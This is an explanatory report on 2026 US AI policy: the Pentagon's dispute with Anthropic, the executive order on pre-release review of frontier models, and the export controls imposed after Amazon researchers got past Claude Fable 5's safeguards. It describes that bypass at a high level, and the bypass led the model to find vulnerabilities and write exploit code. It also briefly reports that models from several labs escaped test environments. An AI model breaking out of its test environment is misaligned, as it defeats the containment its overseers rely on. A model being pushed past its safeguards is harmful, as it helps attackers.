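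On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

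A victory might not bring back the Pentagon's business. Michael told reporters that the military had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by 10 September, and it had finished moving Maven months earlier. Citing the BBC, 정 (2026) reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the military stopped using Claude by 5 October, after originally planning to finish by the end of August. Scientific American explained that staff had to remove Claude from each system separately and that every replacement had to pass strict security reviews. The same obstacles would slow a return to Claude.

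### A supply risk and a strategic asset

In February, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security, and a designation that treated it as a danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Mythos Preview made Anthropic more valuable to the government. The company briefed senior officials on the model before offering it outside the company in April, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and White House officials discussed possible collaboration. News reports around that time said the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies' use of it. The NSA, which gathers foreign communications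 and protects government networks, is part of the Defense Department. Lin found this cooperation inconsistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic would sabotage its models.

A more charitable explanation is that the Pentagon saw a risk in depending on Claude because it was so useful. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael described a "whoa moment" when Pentagon leaders realised how much they relied on one software provider with no alternative. If that provider can refuse the military's terms, relying on it becomes riskier as its model improves.

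Dependence on a supplier is a good reason to hire others, as the Pentagon did, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all or to describe the company as a potential saboteur. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply stop buying a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

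The type of work probably also made cooperation on Mythos easier. Officials could use the model to find flaws in critical software without resolving the dispute over autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's rules for national-security customers also already allowed cyber operations, even offensive ones.

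## What does the US pre-release review ask of developers?

The US government asks developers to let it test certain models for up to 30 days before outside partners get them, and to choose those partners together with officials. President Trump ordered this review on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. The review applies to "covered frontier models", whose cyber abilities exceed a secret threshold. Developers may decline to take part. About three weeks after the order, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI objected but agreed. Critics argue that a large developer could not safely have refused.

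### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out the review. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to create a test for identifying covered models and a framework for sharing those models with the government. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, led the work. CAISI, which had the testing agreements with developers, was involved only through its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the three agencies had to consult.

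Clause (a) requires officials to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how well a model must do on it to count as covered. The director of the NSA decides whether each model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Developers learn the results "as appropriate".

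Keeping the benchmark secret has some advantages. If it were public, foreign intelligence services could learn which attack methods worry the NSA most, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But a developer that can't see the threshold will struggle to predict whether its next model will cross it. OpenAI's own cyber thresholds, by contrast, are public.

The threshold also covers only the danger from hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Misleading its users would not make a model qualify either, though that was one of OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

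Clause (b) lists what a developer can do under the voluntary framework:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access.

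The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October and to everyone else two weeks later, the government could have it from 1 September, 44 days before the public. The order sets no minimum for how long the government has the model and no limit on how long partners may have it to themselves. It also doesn't specify what happens if the tests go badly.

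Under clause (c), Section 3 can't be read as authorizing a mandatory licence, permit or advance clearance for new models. This protection is limited because the clause applies only to Section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used against Anthropic ten days later. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't sue over a breach of clause (c) alone.

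The president had rejected a stricter version. A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. Ninety days would have been a long time in this market, since Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 about twelve weeks after Fable 5. The final order also added the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted. Before the May draft, some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. The FDA must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, but both the draft and the final order ruled out that kind of approval for AI models.

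Developers that take part can expect closer cooperation with security agencies, but also more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models and tested them with attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The service, which advises Congress, also warned that agencies holding sensitive details about many models would be an attractive target for hackers.

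The order treats covered models as useful as well as dangerous. Section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Choosing partners is therefore partly a way to get strong models to defenders who might otherwise be the last to receive them.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI was nearly ready to release GPT-5.6 only weeks after the order, before the framework existed. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to give the model only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models three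 days after they launched.

A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The day before the news broke, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

OpenAI began the preview on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited access at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". OpenAI objected that the process kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad, but accepted the limit as the quickest way to a wider release.

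Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, did not reach OpenAI's highest danger category. In the company's tests, it found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working exploit. The government was therefore more cautious about Sol than OpenAI's published thresholds required.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company described sending names to officials, who gave feedback. They also reported that the government had to clear customers before they got access. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reported that the government had individually approved each of about 20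 partners. If officials could reject a name, there is little practical difference between feedback and approval.

During the preview, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general release. OpenAI released it on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), which was 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic suspended its models on 12 June, so the government was involved for at least 27 days, though officials may not have had the model itself for all of that time.

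It is hard to tell whether those two weeks made the model safer. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). OpenAI had also planned two more weeks of testing by human experts during the preview, so some of the changes may have come from its own work. Altman approved of government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next round to go more smoothly.

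OpenAI and the White House then disagreed about whether the government had given permission. Smillie reported that OpenAI said it had received a "green light" from the government's leadership, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) used the same words, citing a source. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official described the order accurately, but the statement is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's wish to see the model approved.

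### Officials, partner lists and the clearinghouse

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating who could use new frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The report, which relied on two unnamed people, concerned the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, which the companies had previously controlled. The White House again described participation as voluntary.

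CNBC's sources linked this power to Gold Eagle, a programme the White House had launched on 14 July. Quartz (2026), drawing on the same report, described Gold Eagle as a central body that would decide which partners got access to new models.

Gold Eagle is officially the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Section 2 of the order called for. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it with voluntary help from industry, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). When many organisations scan the same software with similar models, they are likely to find the same flaws, and the software's maintainers may then receive many duplicate reports, some of them wrong. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, check that reported flaws are real, and get patches for the most urgent ones out first.

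When Gold Eagle launched, the White House had not explained how companies would join or how the clearinghouse would protect reports of unfixed flaws, as Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) pointed out. A collection of such reports would be very useful to an attacker. The Congressional Research Service added that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

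Section 2 of the order gives the clearinghouse no role in choosing who may use a model. Under Section 3, developers and officials are supposed to make that choice together. If CNBC's sources were right, Gold Eagle had taken on a task outside the order's description of the clearinghouse.

Anthropic's later rules suggest that by October officials had a more limited role, with a say over the most sensitive users but not control of the whole list. Officials help review applications for Specialized Access, the company's highest cyber tier, but they could hardly review every individual who applies for Defense Access, the lowest.

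### A framework that nobody outside can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. It did not publish the text. An official told Axios that the text is unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

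The next day, officials went through the framework at the White House with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, Fortune (2026) reported. According to a second Fortune (2026) article, those present agreed to the arrangement, but smaller AI developers were unhappy with the secrecy. A company that was not invited could not know whether its next model would be covered.

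Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. The table compares the order with their description, as reported in Axios' *Scoop* on the framework's contents.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Framework, as reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks |
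| Open models | No separate rule | Excluded |
| Who is responsible | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several agencies carry out the review |
| Stage of development | Developers can ask about models still in development | Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to public release |
| Protection of the model | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed logs of who uses the model, and limits on employees' access |

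The reported definition is vague because it's unclear under the framework what counts as "state-of-the-art" or as a national-security risk. The classified benchmark may settle this for the companies that know the results. Many developers with less advanced models would probably fall outside the framework.

The preference for nearly finished models lets officials test something close to what customers will get, including its safeguards. But if they find a serious problem, the developer has less time to fix it and more money at stake in the launch.

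The limits on employees' access could be the most burdensome part of the review for developers. Axios did not specify whether they apply to the developer's staff, the government's or both. If they apply to the developer's staff, the developer might have to stop most of its researchers from using its best model for up to 30 days. Developers normally use new models internally well before release. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it.

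The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments. Several senators had written to the administration asking for details.

### Why leave out open-weight models?

The framework reportedly excludes open models and says it should not be read as restricting them after release. Excluding them is a mistake from a safety standpoint, because testing before release is most useful for models whose weights can't be recalled once published.

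There are practical reasons for excluding open models. American officials couldn't make Chinese developers submit their models, so reviewing American open models might only push users towards Chinese ones. The best closed models were ahead of the best open ones at the time, so closed models were the more urgent concern. The American open-model industry also has influential supporters, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He met Trump and Lutnick in the week before the August briefing, and Nvidia staff took part in the meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nobody has shown that these contacts influenced the rule.

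Under the exclusion, Meta's closed model Muse Wonder could be covered if it is capable enough, but Muse Spark Open could not. In principle, a developer could avoid the review by publishing a model's weights. Few would do so for that reason alone, since it means giving away a product that was very expensive to train. But the exclusion will matter more as open models improve.

### The order and accord of 29 September

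On 29 September Trump signed another executive order on AI, and he and the heads of six companies signed an accord. The order replaced the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order also told federal agencies to use the new term in official communications.

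The accord has more to do with safety. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should:

- monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that it doesn't break into systems in unintended ways;
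- have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this.

The accord fills some of the gaps in the June review. It covers biology and alignment, and it applies throughout a model's life, not only in the last weeks before release. Its language on unintended hacking followed several incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of test environments.

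But the accord adds no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories agreed, though, that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Regular outside audits and a board committee that receives their results could still be a real change for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had safety frameworks, depending on how independent the auditors are.

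### Which later models did officials review?

There is little public evidence after GPT-5.6. The NSA's designations depend on a classified test, and the order doesn't require anyone to announce them. A review could therefore happen without outsiders hearing of it.

| Model | Release | Evidence of a US government review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Partners on 26 June, general release on 9 July | CAISI tested it, before the framework existed |
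| GPT-6 Astra | Phased, from 3 September | OpenAI told the White House about the delay in August; review unconfirmed |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Cyber defenders in late October, wider release from 10 November | The software directory TrustList reports that Google entered it in the voluntary process |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Unconfirmed |

A phased release is weak evidence that a model was reviewed. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a rollout that resembles the GPT-5.6 preview, but OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful because it had just rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. The evidence of a review is more direct for Gemini 4 Carbon, but it comes from a directory entry and doesn't establish what officials tested or found.

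GPT-6.2 Astra looks like the kind of model the framework was written for. It is closed, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity. Yet Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) reports that it came out in ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the API on the same day.

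In June, OpenAI held back for 13 days a model that it rated below Critical. In November, it offered one rated Critical to paying subscribers immediately. This suggests that a public waiting period is not a fixed requirement, but it doesn't show that OpenAI skipped the review, because the government could have had the model for weeks before 17 November. Officials may have become more comfortable with OpenAI's safeguards, done their work earlier and privately, or asked for less.

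### How voluntary is it?

The review is legally voluntary. The order sets no penalty for developers that don't take part, and clause (c) disclaims any licensing power. According to the legal journal Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have required advance clearance without statutory authority. The journal expected courts to block any attempt.

Critics are more concerned about pressure. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but noted how much official machinery it created. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, went further, arguing from the order of events: the government promised not to license models, then used export controls to force two of them off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted a limit it didn't want. On this view, the treatment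 of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer.

The timing is consistent with the threat having worked that way, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI had begun working with officials on the release before the export controls, and it already had a testing agreement with CAISI. It also had a commercial motive to stay on good terms with the government, which was a customer and was writing the coming framework. Still, OpenAI agreed to the restriction only two weeks after Anthropic lost its products, and that loss probably played some part in the decision.

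Roytburg and Nolan reported that the critics include Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers.

An informal system can be worse for a developer than a formal one. An agency that refuses a licence usually has to apply published criteria and give reasons, and the company can appeal. A developer that gets an unwelcome request by telephone has none of these protections. The Center for American Progress worried that officials could favour friendly companies, or even give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other. These examples are hypothetical, but the concern about favouritism is reasonable because a federal judge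 had found that the same administration punished Anthropic for its public criticism, although an appeals court later took the government's side in a related case.

The Congressional Research Service raised the opposite concern, that the review might be too weak. The government could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part or if the threshold left the model out. Both concerns can be justified. OpenAI and Google sell to the government and need its goodwill, so they have strong reasons to cooperate. A developer with few federal contracts and an open-weight model has much less to lose by declining, and the framework wouldn't cover its model.

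The best test would be for a large developer to refuse a request and release its model on schedule. OpenAI came closest in June, when it objected publicly but complied. A developer considering refusal would have to take into account the Commerce Department's export powers, which don't depend on the order or on anyone's consent.

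## How did two Anthropic models come under export controls?

The US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after their launch. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic considered this much less serious than officials did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person used either model, and the company turned both off for everyone. Lutnick let some organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had blocked the technique and promised to work more closely with the government.

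### A dispute before the launch

Officials and Anthropic had already fallen out over who could use the earlier Mythos Preview. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. The White House told Axios that this case first led it to threaten export controls (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic replied that Anthropic had cut off the company without needing a threat. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

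Anthropic says it had the government's explicit approval to release Fable 5. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told officials about the 9 June date several times and nobody objected. But the government had no formal procedure for approving a model, and the executive order of 2 June gave officials until August to design even a voluntary review. Anthropic could therefore have taken one office's consent as the government's approval when that consent did not bind the Commerce Department.

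### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models through its own cloud service. After Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards, Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat it posed to banks. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass that day, but also said he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models, Herrera and Nolan reported.

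Other reports suggest the warning was less accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company was given 90 minutes, in a call at 1 p.m. Washington time, to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic did not comply. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend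 access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for exports that normally wouldn't require one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, usually handles these letters. This one required a licence to send either model to any country or provide it to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organisations incorporated elsewhere, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

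The licence requirement also applied inside the United States. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. A Canadian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's San Francisco office would therefore have needed a licence to use the company's own model.

Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models, but did not present evidence for it. The letter also relied on a 2018 law that allows controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). Lawyers dispute whether either legal basis covers the use of a model over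 the internet.

### Why Anthropic cut off Americans too

Anthropic cut off American citizens' access to Fable 5, which the letter did not require, because the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't tell Americans apart from foreign users. A billing or internet address can suggest where someone is, but not their citizenship. For business customers, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of each employee who used the model. Mistakenly giving a foreign user access could have brought the "prompt criminal and civil penalties" that the letter threatened.

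Mythos 5 had far fewer users, and Anthropic knew which organisations they worked for. But the same problem remained, because an American bank or software company can employ many foreign engineers.

Anthropic could apply for export licences, but this would not solve the problem quickly. The company said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and the State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications.

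### How serious was the bypass?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and already known. It did not mention the exploit code until 30 June.

Anthropic then tested whether less capable models could do the same. When it restored Fable, it reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable's classifiers blocked as a precaution. The Kimi result also weakens the stated reason for the controls, because if a Chinese model could produce these results, Chinese military intelligence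 could have obtained them without Fable 5.

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings, and that defenders need AI models to do this kind of work. On 14 June, more than a hundred security and technology executives wrote to the government asking it to lift the controls. They argued that it had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

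Officials maintained that the bypass gave access to dangerous cyber abilities. One told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as national-security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. On this view, even though weaker models could find the same flaws, officials could still worry about what else Fable might do for someone who got past its safeguards.

Amazon's examples involved flaws that weaker models could also find, so they don't show whether the technique would have worked on flaws that are harder to find. Anthropic's outside testers had found no universal jailbreak, which suggests a broad failure was unlikely. The officials' public statements included no technical evidence of such a failure.

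Officials may also have had unpublished information. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. That would explain the rush, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

The two sides also disagreed about Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix the problem. Anthropic couldn't have trained and tested a new classifier within the 90-minute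 deadline, so withdrawing the models was the only realistic way to comply.

### The partial return of Mythos 5

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were discussing a joint framework for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

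To learn what standard the government was applying, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. They requested the technical evidence, the criteria for lifting the controls, and the results of any tests of other companies' models. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the factual basis for the decision and had a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

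Lutnick loosened the controls on 26 June, the day OpenAI began its restricted preview of GPT-5.6. He wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" with the government and that safeguards were now good enough for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 US institutions regained access, as the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reported.

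Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back before Fable, the public version. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who might get the models, because they could check a list of organisations but not Fable's huge customer base. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The table compares the three letters.

| | 12 June | 26 June | 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
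| Mythos 5 | Licence required for every foreign person | No licence required for listed organisations, their foreign staff or Anthropic's foreign staff | No licence required |
| Fable 5 | Licence required for every foreign person | Unchanged | No licence required |
| Lutnick's stated reason | Risk that foreign military-intelligence users could obtain the models | Progress in talks; adequate safeguards for trusted partners | A new BIS evaluation of the risk |

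### What Anthropic gave in return

The letter of 30 June went to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic's technical change was the new classifier trained to block Amazon's technique. Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

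- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, officials will get earlier access to both the model and its safeguards. Anthropic staff will work with them during testing.
- Anthropic will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards so that officials can test them.
- The government will see Anthropic's reports on misuse before publication, and the company will take part in the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
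- Anthropic will set up teams to work on the government's security priorities and provide computing power for government testing and research.
- The company will help to develop a voluntary security and testing standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic also created a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. The company promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks.

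It isn't clear how many of these promises Lutnick required. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic said some of them continued earlier work, and its published list has no deadlines or penalties.

Government officials accepted a fix for one jailbreak technique, together with earlier access and faster warnings, although the model could still be jailbroken. Anthropic had to add a safeguard against behaviour it considered harmless.

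### The effect on customers and cloud providers

Amazon's cloud customers also lost the models. Amazon Web Services announced at 9:26 p.m. Washington time on 12 June that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Foundry service and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot lost Fable 5 too, and that sessions already running began to fail. Older Claude models, including Opus 4.8, kept working.

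The suspension most disrupted customers who had started building Fable 5 into their products. Legion LegalTech, an American start-up, was adding it to software that drafts and manages legal cases. Legion sued the government on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit produced no ruling on whether the controls were lawful.

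Security teams also lost time. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that many companies had been using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities and test their defences. She warned that the suspension left them less time to prepare before attackers learned to make full use of such models. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unfixed as a result or how much revenue Anthropic lost.

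### The limits that remained on Mythos

After 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to foreign users. But when it announced the end of the controls, it had restored the model only to a set of US organisations, and was still working with the government to extend access to its other US and international partners. In September, the newer Mythos 5.1 was also available only to a set of US organisations.

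Anthropic presented this coordination as part of its cooperation with the government. It had a strong reason to cooperate because Lutnick could send another letter at any time.

### The July testimony

On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the agency's budget. He asked for more enforcement staff in his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), which did not mention Anthropic. Lawmakers raised the subject in their questions.

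Kessler told them that no interagency review had taken place before the June letter and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally have to be involved when a company applies for a licence, but not when BIS informs a company that it needs one. Commerce could therefore impose the controls on Anthropic alone.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about the report that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler said it was done elsewhere in the department and cited CAISI.

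Jassy's call and an evaluation could both have contributed to the controls. Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch, so officials already knew something about the model when Jassy called. But Kessler did not describe what the evaluation found. If the controls were based on CAISI's work, it is odd that its researchers, according to Anthropic, thought highly of even the original safeguards. Officials may have been more worried about the underlying model than about its safeguards.

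Kessler called the controls a step towards government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Asked whether there would be public rules for the whole industry, Kessler replied, "I think that's going to happen." Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

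Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the process in the June executive order. That process is officially voluntary, so the answer was a fairly open warning to developers thinking of declining.

In the October prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic listed the June controls among the government actions that could hurt its business and warned investors that it could face similar ones in future, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

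## Does using a model over the internet count as an export?

For 17 years before the June letter, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publicly told companies that running software on an American server for foreign users was not an export, as long as those users got no copy of it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nevertheless treated the use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as an export. No court has ruled on whether that was lawful. A BIS rule issued in November 2026 deals with remote access to chips, not models.

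### What export law covers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. A company needs a licence only if the regulations cover the item, the transaction counts as an export or a similar transfer, and a rule or a letter from BIS requires one.

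The regulations cover physical goods, software and technology. The 2018 act defines "technology" narrowly, as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For example, a machine tool is a physical good, and the plans for building it are technology.

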